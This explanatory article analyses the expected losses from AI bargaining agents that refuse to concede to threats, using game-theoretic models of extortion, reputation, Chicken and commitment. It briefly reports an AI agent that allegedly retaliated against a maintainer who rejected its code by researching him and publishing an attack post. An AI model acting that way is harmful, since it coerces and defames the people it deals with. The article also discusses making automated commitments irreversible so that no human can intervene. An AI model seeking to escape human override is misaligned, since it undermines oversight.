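# The expected cost of AI agents that refuse to yield when threats are carried out

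## What is lost when a threat is carried out, and how to count it

A hard-line agent is an AI agent that refuses to concede under pressure, even when conceding would be less harmful to it than the threatened action. Such an agent may deter many threats, since there is little reason to make a demand that never brings in money. Some threats will still come, and when the agent refuses, the threatener may carry them out, which tends to leave both sides worse off. The expected cost of a hard-line agent is the size of that loss multiplied by how often it occurs. Anyone deciding whether to deploy one has to weigh this cost against the threats the agent deters.

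Economists have studied the underlying problem since at least the 1950s, with wage talks, house sales and nuclear retaliation in mind. It now applies to AI agents too, because people have begun to let them buy, sell and answer demands on their behalf. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) reported that some language models in preliminary experiments seemed inclined never to give in to threats. They wrote that it was unclear whether this was a reasonable strategy.

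One of the 101 test scenarios concerns David, who owns a restaurant. A fraudulent firm called ScamCo offers him a place in its online directory for a hefty fee, and he declines. ScamCo then phones and threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant unless he buys the listing. The campaign would cost ScamCo money to run. Suppose David has left the answer to an AI purchasing agent. If the agent pays, David loses the fee and ScamCo gains it, so the payment is a transfer. If the agent refuses and ScamCo carries out the threat, David keeps the fee but loses customers, and ScamCo loses the price of the campaign. Their combined losses in this second case are deadweight loss.

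*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) includes an example in which Sona offers Ravi a car for $600. She bought it for $500, and it is worth $900 to him. An ordinary sale leaves Ravi $300 better off and Sona $100, for a total gain of $400. If Ravi instead gets a gun and demands the car for nothing, and Sona hands it over, he gains $900 and she loses $500. The total is still $400, because the robbery has only moved $600 from her to him compared with the sale. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he gets nothing and she loses $1,000. Together they are then $1,400 worse off than if the sale had taken place, counting the $1,000 of harm and the $400 they would have gained from the sale.

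The robbery leaves the total unchanged only because the car still ends up with the person who has more use for it. Other concessions can change the total. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a rival, Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob leaves, Alice's gain need not equal his loss, and their customers have one fewer shop. Treating a concession as a pure transfer is therefore an approximation, and it is more accurate for fees and ransoms than for other concessions.

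### The threat game

Game theorists reduce cases like David's to a game between two players who move in turn and meet only once.

1. The threatener decides whether to make a threat. Preparing one costs it a little: it has to find a target, work out what would hurt and make the call.
2. The target yields or refuses. If it yields, the demanded sum passes to the threatener and the game ends.
3. If the target refuses, the threatener either carries out the threat, which harms the target and costs the threatener something, or drops it, which costs neither of them anything more.

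Such a game is usually solved by working backward from the last step. By then the target has refused and the threatener can no longer collect the fee. Carrying out the threat would cost the threatener money and bring none in, so a threatener that cares only about its own payoff drops it. The target can predict this, so it refuses. The threatener can predict the refusal, so it avoids the cost of preparing the threat. This solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan remains its best choice at every point the game could reach. The threatener makes no threat and the target pays no fee, so a hard-line agent costs its owner nothing.

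This result is easy to overturn. In 1976 the economist Reinhard Selten built a kidnapping version of the game, which *Kidnapping Model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates and extends. The kidnapper names a ransom, the family offers some amount up to the full demand, and the kidnapper frees or kills the hostage. The police are equally likely to catch him either way. Killing is never in his interest, because he loses the ransom he would have kept if he escaped and faces a punishment at least as heavy if he is caught. Selten assumed that a low offer may still provoke him to kill. The probability of this is highest when the family offers nothing, where it equals *s*, a value between 0 and 1, and it falls linearly to zero as the offer approaches the full demand.

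That one assumption is enough to make extortion work. If the family would lose *W* from the hostage's death, a family that offers nothing expects to lose *sW*. The kidnapper's best demand is the largest one that the family will still meet in full. Allowing for the chance that the police recover the money, paying it costs the family *sW*/(1 + *s*) on average, which is always less than *sW*. So the family pays and the hostage goes free, provided that the risk of capture is low enough for kidnapping to be profitable. For illustration, if *s* is 0.25 and *W* is 100, the expected loss is 20 from paying and 25 from refusing. The family pays because the kidnapper might irrationally kill the hostage, which never happens in equilibrium but would happen a quarter of the time if the family refused on principle.

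### Why threateners go through with it

Selten's probability can stand for several quite different things. Sometimes the threatener has tied its own hands in advance, which is what a commitment does. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who makes an enforceable bet with a third party: he will pay no more than $16,000 for it, or forfeit $5,000. After that, walking away really is better for him than paying $17,000, and the seller can see as much. (Schelling noticed a weakness in the scheme. The forfeit would go to somebody, so the seller can approach that somebody and bargain for the buyer's release.)

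The same device works for punishments. The Soviet Union built an automated system, Perimeter, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) cite it as a commitment that left little chance of calling off the launch once it was triggered. They expect this irreversibility to be a reason for handing such decisions to AI agents, since a commitment may convince others only to the extent that no human can step in.

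Reputation can make a threat credible without a separate commitment mechanism. Schelling observed that an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more effectively than a private driver can, because it needs people to believe its threats after future accidents. A suit that loses money may therefore still be worth bringing. Targets can build a reputation for toughness in the same way.

People may also refuse out of spite. Schelling allowed that the seller might keep the house out of anger at the buyer's bet, even though selling would still leave the seller better off. Experiments with the ultimatum game show the same pattern. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A purely self-interested responder would accept any positive amount, but people often reject small ones.

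Errors add to the cost of threats even when everybody complies, because a standing punishment can misfire and hit a target that has not refused anything. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated US missile defence system that misfired in 2003, shooting down a British plane and killing both people aboard. Its operators had one minute to override it but trusted it instead.

Carrying out a threat is sometimes rational because it leaves the attacker better off. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) models an attacker who has obtained the keys of validators, the computers that maintain the ledger of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and put down a deposit as security. The attacker demands a ransom and threatens to trigger "slashing", the confiscation of some of that deposit. If slashing costs the attacker anything at all, the attacker has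 a reason not to do it once the victim has refused. But the network may pay a reward to whoever reports a misbehaving validator, and an attacker who can collect it has a motive to follow through. Iqbal and colleagues found a similar exception in the kidnapping game. When they let the chance of capture depend on whether the hostage was killed or released, killing could become the kidnapper's better choice if release made capture more likely.

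### Counting the loss

To turn this into an expected loss, take every occasion on which somebody could threaten the agent as one opportunity. Seven quantities then matter:

- *a*, the attempt rate: the share of opportunities in which somebody makes a threat
- *r*, the probability that the target refuses
- *e*, the probability that the threatener carries out the threat after a refusal
- *T*, the transfer: what passes to the threatener if the target yields
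- *d*, the harm to the target if the threatener carries out the threat
- *k*, the cost to the threatener of carrying it out
- *c*, the cost to the threatener of preparing the threat

A threat can end in three ways. With probability 1 − *r* the target yields and loses *T*, which the threatener gains. With probability *re* the target refuses and the threatener goes through with it, so that the target loses *d* and the threatener *k*. Otherwise the threat was a bluff and nothing further happens. The threatener has spent *c* in every case. Per opportunity this gives

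target's own loss = *a*[(1 − *r*)*T* + *red*]

joint loss = *a*[*c* + *re*(*d* + *k*)]

The transfer cancels out in the second line because one party gains what the other loses. The cost *k* appears only in the second line because the target does not bear it.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that *T* = 10, *d* = 40, *k* = 10, *e* = 0.6 and *c* = 1. Once a threat has arrived, the target loses 10 if it yields and 0.6 × 40 = 24 on average if it refuses, so an agent that refuses is a hard-liner in the full sense. Suppose also that an agent that always yields receives a threat in half of all opportunities, and one that always refuses receives a threat in a tenth of them.

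| | Attempt rate | Target's own loss | Threatener's net gain | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that always yields | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent that always refuses | 0.1 | 2.4 | −0.7 | 3.1 |

The firm agent's owner loses less than half as much as the yielding agent's owner, although each threat that does arrive costs more than twice as much. The joint loss of the owner and the threatener, however, is about six times as large, because the money the yielding agent lost mostly went to the threatener, while what the firm agent loses is destroyed.

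The owner loses 24 per threat with a firm agent and 5 per opportunity with a yielding one, so firmness benefits the owner once the firm agent's attempt rate is below 5/24, or about 0.21. For the two parties together, each threat against a firm agent causes a loss of 31, compared with 0.5 per opportunity with a yielding agent, so the rate has to fall below 0.5/31, or about 0.016. Refusal therefore has to deter about 58 percent of threats before the owner gains and about 97 percent before the two parties together do. These percentages depend on the ratios *T*/*ed* and *c*/(*c* + *e*(*d* + *k*)), not on the starting rate of one half. The second ratio is tiny whenever threats are easy to make and very harmful to suffer.

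In the wide range between the two thresholds, an owner has good reason to deploy a hard-line agent even though the two parties jointly lose by it. Whether that joint loss matters depends on who is making the threat. Few people would regret ScamCo's lost fees. If the threatener's gains and losses count at half weight, the break-even attempt rate in the illustration is 0.1, and if they are ignored altogether, it returns to the owner's 0.21. But many threateners are not swindlers. A union that threatens a strike is making a threat in this sense, and so is an insurer that threatens to sue. A company whose agents are on both sides of many negotiations would bear both parties' losses, so the joint figure is the relevant one for it.

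The total loss to society also depends on third parties. Some of the diners whom ScamCo's rumours drive away from David will eat next door, so part of *d* is a gain to the neighbour, and society loses less than *d* + *k*. The loss is greater than *d* + *k* where bystanders suffer, as in a strike or a war.

The harm *d* is also hard to measure, even for the person who suffers it. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then searched his past contributions and personal information and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Axios, in *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), reported the agent's authorship as an allegation, and Shambaugh's early posts left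 open whether a human had prompted it. The harm followed a refusal, but it was not an executed threat because the agent had made no threat beforehand.

Shambaugh at first called the attack ineffectual, but within days he wrote that it had been effective, because about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side. He also reported that the project would not have merged the code anyway, since the speed-up turned out to be too fragile to be worth the effort. An agent that can research and publish such a post by itself needs little of anyone's time or money to do it, so *c* and *k* are small while *d* is as large as ever.

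Most of the disagreement over hard-line agents is about the size of three quantities: how often a refusal ends in harm (*e*), how much value the harm destroys (*d* + *k*), and how far the attempt rate (*a*) falls when threateners expect a refusal. If *e* in the illustration were 0.2 instead of 0.6, refusing would cost the target 8 per threat, less than the 10 it would pay by yielding, and firmness would be the better policy for the owner even if it deterred nobody. If *d* were 400 instead of 40, the owner's break-even attempt rate would drop from 0.21 to about 0.02. The illustration simply assumes that *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A well-informed threatener would never threaten the firm agent, since each attempt costs it 7 on average and never earns anything, so the remaining attempts must come from threateners who do not know the agent is firm or who have motives other than the money.

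### Losses without a threat

Value can also be lost without a threat. Schelling distinguished the part of bargaining in which the parties look for deals that benefit both from the part in which more for one means less for the other. In the second part, there is usually a range of outcomes that both parties prefer to no agreement, but each wants a different one. If they can't agree on one, the negotiation ends in an impasse.

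The house in the earlier example is worth $20,000 to the buyer. If the seller would accept as little as $15,000, a sale at any price in between creates $5,000 of value for the two of them. An AI agent that buys the house at the midpoint gains $2,500 for its owner. One that commits itself to paying no more than $16,000 gains $4,000 whenever the seller accepts. If the seller refuses three times in ten, out of spite or because the seller has already committed to accepting no less than $19,000, the firm agent still averages $2,800. As with threats, this policy is better for the owner but worse for the two parties combined. The seller's average gain falls from $2,500 to $700, and together they lose an average of $1,500 per negotiation.

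Hammond and colleagues count both kinds of loss as conflict. They define conflict as any outcome, among parties whose goals partly diverge, that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would have made one party better off without making another worse off. By that definition, David's paying ScamCo is hardly a conflict, because only the resources used to make the threat were wasted. A failed house sale is a conflict even if there was no hostility between the parties.

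A hard-line agent's expected loss from impasse is the probability that its firmness prevents a deal, multiplied by what the deal was worth. This is in addition to the loss from threats. The loss from impasse is limited to what the trade would have brought the two parties, plus the time they spent talking. For Ravi and Sona that is $400, and the other $1,000 comes only from the gun.

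## The case for refusing: threats that never pay are seldom made

Defenders of hard-line agents argue that such an agent receives few threats because it refuses to yield to them, so it should not be judged only by what it loses after one arrives.

Schelling made the general argument in a 1956 essay that became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". There is no point in pressing a negotiator to concede if he has no power to do so. In one of Schelling's examples, a law fixes a government delegation's position and the legislature will not meet again before the talks end, so the other countries can see that the delegates cannot concede. He also mentions time locks on bank vaults, and trucks marked with a notice that the driver does not control the alarm or the lock, so a robber who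 reads it gains nothing by threatening the driver.

Schelling thought that a person who seems too obstinate to heed a threat may deter others from making it, and that real obstinacy works better than pretending because it is more convincing. People who build a hard-line agent are trying to give it real obstinacy.

### When a threat is worth making

A threatener that cares only about its own payoff makes a threat only if the payment it expects is greater than the cost of preparing the threat plus the expected cost of carrying it out. In the symbols of the loss formulas, with *r* now standing for the chance of refusal that the threatener expects, this means

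(1 − *r*)*T* > *c* + *rek*

which is the same as *r* < (*T* − *c*)/(*T* + *ek*). With the invented numbers of the earlier illustration (*T* = 10, *c* = 1, *e* = 0.6, *k* = 10), the right-hand side is 9/16. Threats stop once threateners expect refusal more than about 56 percent of the time, so even an agent that sometimes gives way can be a bad target.

Play then rarely reaches the branch of the game in which a threat is carried out. In the illustration, if only one opportunity in a hundred brings a threat, the owner of a firm agent loses 0.24 per opportunity and the two parties together lose 0.31. With an agent that always yields, those losses are 5 and 0.5. Schelling had similarly noticed that the more certain a threatener is to carry out a threat, the less likely he is to have to.

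However, the 56 percent figure depends on threats being fairly expensive. An automated blackmailer for whom preparing a threat and carrying it out cost only 0.1 each would keep making threats until it expected refusal more than 98 percent of the time. Rare threats also keep the average loss small only if the harm from each one is limited. If the harm to the target were 4,000 instead of 40, one threat per hundred opportunities would cost the owner an average of 24 per opportunity, nearly five times what the yielding agent pays.

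### The chain-store paradox

Schelling's delegates and truck drivers have something that prevents them from yielding. A target without such a device might hope that a record of past refusals will protect it just as well. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) gives a reason to doubt that this can work.

Suppose a chain has a branch in each of twenty towns, and in each town one local rival is considering opening a competing shop. The rivals decide one after another, and each can see what happened to those before it. If a rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that loses money for both. In this example, the rival is the threatener and the chain is the target. Sharing the market corresponds to yielding, and the price war to a refusal that ends in harm. Common sense suggests the chain should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

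Working backward gives the opposite answer. After the twentieth rival there is nobody left to scare, so the chain shares that market, and the rival, knowing this, opens. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't keep the twentieth rival out, so the chain shares the nineteenth market too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival opens and the chain never fights. Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, pointed out the odd implication that even if the chain had fought every rival so far, the next would be just as confident that it wouldn't fight. Selten himself found the disagreement between the theory and plausible behaviour disturbing, and thought that explaining how people really behave would take a theory of limited rationality.

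### How a little doubt protects the target

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept the players rational but changed what they know. In their version, the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain is tough, meaning that it likes to fight and will always do so.

The model also applies to threats. Kreps and Wilson scale the payoffs so that a threatener gains *b* when the target yields and loses 1 − *b* when it resists. The threatener goes ahead only if it thinks the chance of resistance is below *b*. This is the threshold from the last calculation in different units (9/16 in the illustration). An ordinary target loses 1 by resisting instead of yielding, but it gains more than 1 for every threatener that stays away. In their worked example, *b* is one half and the target has a one in ten chance of being tough. The reasoning again starts from the end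 of the series.

1. *One threatener left.* An ordinary target yields, since nobody remains to be impressed. The chance of resistance is only the one in ten that the target is tough, so the threatener goes ahead.
2. *Two left.* An ordinary target would now like to pass for tough. If it always resisted, resistance would prove nothing and the last threatener would come anyway. If it never did, a single act of resistance would prove toughness, and imitation would pay. So it resists one time in nine, which is just often enough that a threatener who sees resistance puts the chance of toughness at one half and is indifferent about going ahead. Counting both kinds of target, the chance of resistance is 20 percent, and the threat still comes.
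3. *Three left.* Resistance now only has to raise the chance of toughness to a quarter to make the next threatener hesitate, so an ordinary target can bluff a third of the time. The overall chance of resistance is 40 percent, still too low to deter.
4. *Four left.* The bar falls to an eighth, and the overall chance of resistance rises to 80 percent. The threatener stays away.
5. *Five or more left.* The bar is now a sixteenth or less, which the original one in ten already exceeds. An ordinary target would resist for certain, and nobody tries it.

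In general, with *n* threateners left, the next one stays away if the chance that the target is tough is greater than *bⁿ*. This threshold shrinks so fast as *n* grows that even a very small chance is enough to deter them. If threateners think there is one chance in a thousand that the target is tough, they stay away as long as more than ten of them remain. In a series of a thousand, the target would deter about the first 990 without fighting any of them.

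In Milgrom and Roberts's version, the rivals' doubt is about whether the firm follows a fixed rule, not about what it enjoys. The firm might follow one because it has committed itself in advance or because it isn't a perfect calculator. They worked out an upper limit on how many rivals would ever challenge a firm that always fights. If each rival can earn at least three-quarters as much elsewhere as it would from an unopposed entry, the limit is four when rivals initially put the chance of such a rule at one in a thousand, nine at one in a million and fourteen at one in a billion, however many markets there are. They concluded that predation, their word for the price war, "will only rarely need to be practiced".

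However, the target must have enough to gain from its reputation. In the illustration, the owner loses 14 more by refusing than by yielding (24 against 10), while each avoided threat saves only 10. Kreps and Wilson found that early threateners still stay away in a case like this, although play near the end becomes more complicated. They also found that a target that cares too little about the future gives in to the first challenge. An ordinary target that yields even once loses its reputation, because everybody then knows it is ordinary, and all the remaining threateners come.

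### Why software might refuse more credibly than people

A person can promise to refuse, but a program's owner may be able to show the threatener that the program will refuse. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced an idealised form of this in 2004, called program games, which the Effective Altruism Foundation describes in a 2019 research agenda on cooperation and conflict among AI systems. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's source code. Tennenholtz's example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither can gain by switching to a different program. By the same logic, a target could submit a program that refuses every threat, and a threatener able to read it would have no reason to threaten the target.

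Real agents are a long way from this. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody can look through them and find what makes it refuse. As the Effective Altruism Foundation notes, an agent's commitments are probably only as credible as the agent is interpretable to others. It gives the example of two robots that must each press a button. Even if each robot can read the other's program, it can't be sure that the other will press the button its program selects. People have an advantage in some ways, because evolution gave them signs of anger that are hard to fake, and AI systems have no equivalent. The agent's code also doesn't matter if ScamCo can ring David and get him to overrule the agent.

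Inspectable code helps an agent that really will refuse, but it takes away some of the protection that a bluffing agent gets from its reputation. In the model of Kreps and Wilson, much of the deterrence comes from ordinary targets that pass for tough. Dilmé and Kolb (2025), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, added a public signal of the target's true type after every round. A longer series of rounds makes a tough reputation more valuable, but it also gives threateners more to learn from. They found that an ordinary target can still deter all threats early in a long series if the signals are vague enough or resisting does the target little enough harm. Otherwise, a target that starts with a poor enough reputation faces a threat in the first round, however long the series is.

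Copying is a more practical advantage. Milgrom and Roberts found that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it, and a company may run the same agent in ten thousand negotiations at once. If one copy refuses and takes the loss, that can protect all the others. But threateners have to know that they face the same agent and hear how the earlier cases ended. Schelling made the general point that nobody can stake a reputation on a negotiation if either the opening position or the final outcome is secret. Many settlements are secret. Copying also spreads the damage when an agent gives in, because one concession reveals how every copy behaves. A threatener that gets hold of a copy can even practise on it in private until it finds the kind of pressure that works.

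An agent doesn't get tired or frightened, so a threatener can't expect to wear it down as a kidnapper wears down a family. This helps only if the agent keeps to its policy through long conversations, unfamiliar wording and its developer's next update. After an update, its record of refusals is evidence about the previous version.

### Threateners who are not deterred

A threatener that cannot tell which agents will refuse has to rely on the average refusal rate. If 30 percent of purchasing agents refuse, then *r* is 0.3 for all of them, and in the illustration all of them are worth threatening. The agents that refuse receive as many threats as the others and lose more from each. Defenders reply that this is a reason to publish the policy and get more owners to adopt it. Once more than 56 percent of agents refuse, threats stop for everybody, including the agents that would have paid. The reply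 is sound, but the first owners still bear the losses while the share of agents that refuse is low.

A visible policy of refusing may not deter threats if threateners can misread it. In *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) let the tough chain choose what to commit itself to, and let its rivals observe that choice with a small chance of error. Every rival entered and the chain never fought. Rivals who already have a firm expectation of what the chain has chosen dismiss any contrary sign as an error. Since nothing they see can change their minds, the chain gains nothing by committing itself to fight and does better to choose peace. The rivals can work this out, so they expect peace and enter.

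Defenders of refusal have two answers to this result. Adolph and Wolfstetter mention the first, from Sjaak Hurkens and Eric van Damme, who showed in a simpler game that commitment can keep its value if players may commit to a random choice. Adolph and Wolfstetter were not persuaded, because the usual criteria for choosing between equilibria favour the one in which commitment is worthless. The better answer is that the chain in their model calculates which commitment to make. They note that if the tough chain always fights, their game turns back into that of Kreps and Wilson, and deterrence returns. An agent that its developers trained to refuse, whether or not refusing benefits it, is closer to that case. If Milgrom and Roberts are right, deterrence also requires only a slight initial belief that the agent will refuse, because sceptical threateners will test it a few times and then stop.

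Deterrence works less well against a threatener that has already committed itself. Schelling warned that obstinacy must be visible before the other side commits to a threat. Being out of town when the messenger arrives is no help, he wrote, if the sender can no longer withdraw the threat. He imagined two people bargaining by letter, with each offer binding once signed. Both may sign before either letter arrives, in which case there is no deal.

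Kreps and Wilson found a slower version of the same problem when a single threatener returns repeatedly and neither side is sure how tough the other is. Each side then has a reputation to protect. In every round, an ordinary player gives in with a small probability and otherwise holds out, even when both were almost certain from the start to lose money in the short run.

The usual reply is that the target can commit first, because the owner can publish a policy of refusal on the day the agent goes into service. Schelling added that the danger of both sides committing deters threateners from doing so, since nobody wants to be bound to a threat against a target that cannot yield. These arguments apply only to threateners that check the target's policy before they commit, and one that sends the same irrevocable demand to a million addresses does not.

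Some threateners gain from the harm itself. Both reputation models include them. Kreps and Wilson's strong rival profits from entering even when a price war is certain, and Milgrom and Roberts have rivals with such poor prospects elsewhere that they enter regardless. Suppose the threatener in the illustration gains 2, rather than losing 10, by carrying out the threat. It will always carry it out if the target refuses. Preparing the threat reduces its gain by 1, but it still ends up 1 better off, so a target's reputation for firmness will not deter it.

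Defenders can accept this and ask how common such threateners are. The owner of a firm agent loses the full 40 each time one appears. The owner of a yielding agent loses 5 per opportunity, mostly to threateners that only want money and would have left a firm agent alone. So firmness is still better for the owner if such threateners appear in fewer than one in eight opportunities. For firmness to be better for the owner and the threatener combined, they would have to appear in fewer than about one in eighty.

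## The case against refusing: two firm agents destroy what they fight over

The case for refusal assumes that the other side adapts, but critics of hard-line agents reply that the other side may be just as stubborn. If an agent gains by refusing to back down, a threatener or a rival buyer can too. When two such parties meet, neither gives way.

Game theorists study this with the game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose two agents have a gain of 10 to divide, with all numbers here invented for illustration. Each chooses to yield or stand firm without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each pair is the row agent's payoff.

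| | Other agent yields | Other agent stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Agent stands firm | 8, 2 | −10, −10 |

Three of the four outcomes give the two parties 10 in total, so when one agent stands firm and the other yields, 3 simply moves from one side to the other. If both stand firm, the total falls to −20, a deadweight loss of 30.

If an agent expects the other to stand firm with probability *p*, yielding brings it 5 − 3*p* on average and standing firm brings 8 − 18*p*, so standing firm is better only when *p* is below 0.2. In some equilibria, one agent always stands firm and the other always yields, but two strangers have no obvious way to settle who does which. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each stands firm at random 20 percent of the time, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium. Both then stand firm in 4 percent of games,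 and together they lose an average of 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 per game, or 12 percent of what they had to share.

Making collisions worse reduces this loss. If a collision leaves each side with −100 instead of −10, the agents stand firm only about 2.9 percent of the time, because even a small risk of collision deters them. They collide in one game out of 1,225. Each collision destroys 210, but the expected joint loss falls from 1.2 to about 0.17. More generally, if a collision leaves each side with −*D*, the expected loss is 18/(*D* + 5), so it roughly halves each time the harm doubles.

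### Agents that do not adjust

That result holds only if the agents respond to the higher stakes. Suppose 5 percent of them always stand firm because their developers trained them to, and a collision still leaves each side with −100. The other 95 percent do best to yield every time, because they meet firm opponents more often than the 2.9 percent at which standing firm and yielding are equally good. But two of the fixed agents still meet in one game out of 400, and at 210 per collision the average loss is about 0.53 per game. That is three times the loss in equilibrium, even though every other agent always yields.

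An estimate based on equilibrium therefore understates the loss from agents programmed to stand firm once they exceed the equilibrium share. Below that share, flexible agents compensate by standing firm less often, which keeps the average loss at 0.17. Above it, flexible agents already yield every time and can't compensate further. The loss then grows with the square of the firm share, because a collision takes two firm agents. With 10 to divide in each game, the average loss is 2.1 when 10 percent of agents are firm and 8.4 when 20 percent are.

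The critics' argument therefore conflicts with the advice that more owners should adopt a policy of refusal. That advice suits targets facing a threatener that chooses among them. But when two parties are dividing a gain, each new adopter makes it more likely that two agents who refuse to yield will meet and destroy the gain.

Many owners of firm agents will see no reason to switch, because firmness will seem to work in their own games. With 5 percent of agents firm and the −100 payoff, a firm agent's owner gets 2.6 per game on average, and a flexible agent's owner gets 4.85. But the firm agent collides only about once in twenty games and gets 8 in all the others. After ten games, about 60 percent of owners with firm agents will have seen only wins.

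Running many copies of an agent helps it build a reputation, but it also makes the problem worse because copies can meet each other. If one developer's agent represents 40 percent of all parties and they pair up at random, 16 percent of negotiations will have a copy on each side. If the agent always stands firm, all of those negotiations end in a collision. The developer should notice these losses sooner than a single owner would. If all other agents yield, the developer's customers as a group gain from a firm agent only while it represents less than a sixth of the parties with the −10 payoff, or less than one in 36 with −100.

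Copies of a flexible agent can also collide. Suppose an agent stands firm in a fifth of cases, as in the −10 equilibrium, but decides from the facts of the case instead of by its own random draw. Two copies that see the same facts will make the same choice, so they collide in 20 percent of games instead of 4 percent and lose 6 on average instead of 1.2.

The developer can fix this between copies of its agent by making them recognise each other and split evenly, much as Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with an exact copy of itself. This doesn't help when the agent meets another developer's firm agent or, if the test for a copy is exact, last month's version of itself.

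### Commitments that may not hold

In Chicken the agents simply choose to be firm, but real bargainers usually try to commit to a demand without knowing how well the commitment will hold. Vincent Crawford was the first to model this formally, in 1982, building on Schelling's ideas. Wolitzky (2024) summarises the model in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*. Both players first demand a share of a pie. Each then learns privately how much they would lose by backing down, and decides whether to do so. If the demands add up to more than the pie and neither player backs down, there is no deal.

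A side that backs down might lose votes, or the trust of a union's members. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) gives the example of the Indian campaigner Anna Hazare, who clashed with the government over the contents of an anti-corruption bill. When they made their demands, neither side could be sure which way public opinion would swing. Hazare then won so much support that retreating would have destroyed his credibility with a huge following. The government had less to lose, and it gave way. If both sides had ended up with a large and angry following, neither could have backed down.

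Dutta also works through a simple version of Crawford's model, in which backing down costs a player either nothing or more than the entire pie. Each player independently has the high cost with probability *q*. A player with the high cost will not back down, because even getting nothing is better. For any *q*, there is an equilibrium in which the players make incompatible demands and fail to reach a deal with probability *q*², the chance that both have the high cost. If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement.

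Disagreement is unavoidable when commitment is unlikely because a player who asks for more than an agreed split is then more likely to gain than to lose. The player gains if its demand is locked in and the other player is free, which happens with probability *q*(1 − *q*). It loses if both are locked in, which happens with probability *q*². A gain is more likely than a loss exactly when *q* is below one half. So at *q* = 0.3 no split removes the temptation to ask for more, although the players fail to agree only 9 percent of the time. At *q* = 0.9 an even split can survive, but if the players do make incompatible demands, they lose everything 81 percent of the time.

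Crawford's players each know something the other doesn't, and economists often blame such private information for failed bargains. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) found in *Disagreement and Authority* that two negotiators can fail to agree even when both know the amount to be divided and know each other to be rational. When each side can make an irrevocable commitment at a low cost, disagreement is highly likely in the equilibrium where both use the same strategy. In every equilibrium without random choices, one side takes everything.

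In the version they published in 2008, an attempt to commit succeeds only with a fixed probability *q*. A simplified calculation shows what changes. Suppose that each side can wait or try to commit itself to taking the whole pie, that an attempt costs *f*, and that two uncommitted parties split the pie evenly. One side's expected share is then:

| | Other side waits | Other side tries to commit |
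|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1/2 | (1 − *q*)/2 |
| Try to commit | (1 + *q*)/2 − *f* | (1 − *q*²)/2 − *f* |

If the other side waits, trying to commit gains *q*/2 minus the cost of the attempt. If the other side also tries, it still gains *q*(1 − *q*)/2 minus that cost, because the other side's attempt may fail while one's own succeeds. So both sides commit, whatever they expect of each other, if four conditions hold:

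- each must choose before it sees what the other has done;
- a commitment that takes hold cannot be undone;
- it is not certain to take hold;
- the attempt costs less than *q*(1 − *q*)/2.

Conflict follows whenever both attempts succeed, which happens with probability *q*². If *q* is 0.9 and an attempt uses up 1 percent of the pie, each side expects to end up with 8.5 percent of it, compared with the 50 percent each could have had if both had waited.

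The third condition, that commitments sometimes fail, is surprising. If they never failed, trying to match a committed opponent would waste money, so one side could take everything while the other gave in. That outcome is unfair but destroys almost nothing. Even a slight chance of failure removes it, because the weaker side now has a reason to commit too, in case the opponent's commitment fails. *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen, 2022) reviews this line of work and offers it as an alternative to private information in explaining why bargains break down. This is a problem for anyone who instructs a language model to refuse all concessions, since an instruction that holds in nine conversations out of ten fails often enough to give the other side that reason.

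The loss also depends on how long commitments last. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let commitments wear off at random and allowed negotiators without one to make a new one. The two sides still begin with incompatible demands, but they reach a deal once one side's commitment lapses, so they lose time rather than everything they were bargaining over. The terms are more equal if commitments wear off faster. With more than two parties, the loss also depends on the voting rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* examines groups whose members can declare in advance that they will vote against any proposal giving them too little. If the group has to be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gain. No such equilibrium exists under any majority rule, including one that needs a large majority, presumably because the others can do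 without a member who holds out.

Dutta doubts that conflict is as common as the fixed probability *q* implies. In that model, a demand for the entire pie is as likely to hold as a demand for 55 percent. But a greedier demand leaves the other side less to gain by conceding, so that side's commitment is more likely to hold. Dutta let the cost of backing down take any value in a range, and assumed that both sides learn the costs almost exactly before they decide whether to concede. If both face the same uncertain cost, they never disagree. If their costs are independent but tend to be high enough, they don't disagree either, and an even split is an equilibrium.

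Which version fits an AI agent depends on how the agent decides whether to concede. An agent that weighs what it would lose by conceding is like Dutta's players, and moderate demands should do well against it. A hard-line agent refuses small and large demands alike, so moderation by the other side doesn't make a deal more likely, which is closer to Ellingsen and Miettinen's fixed probability.

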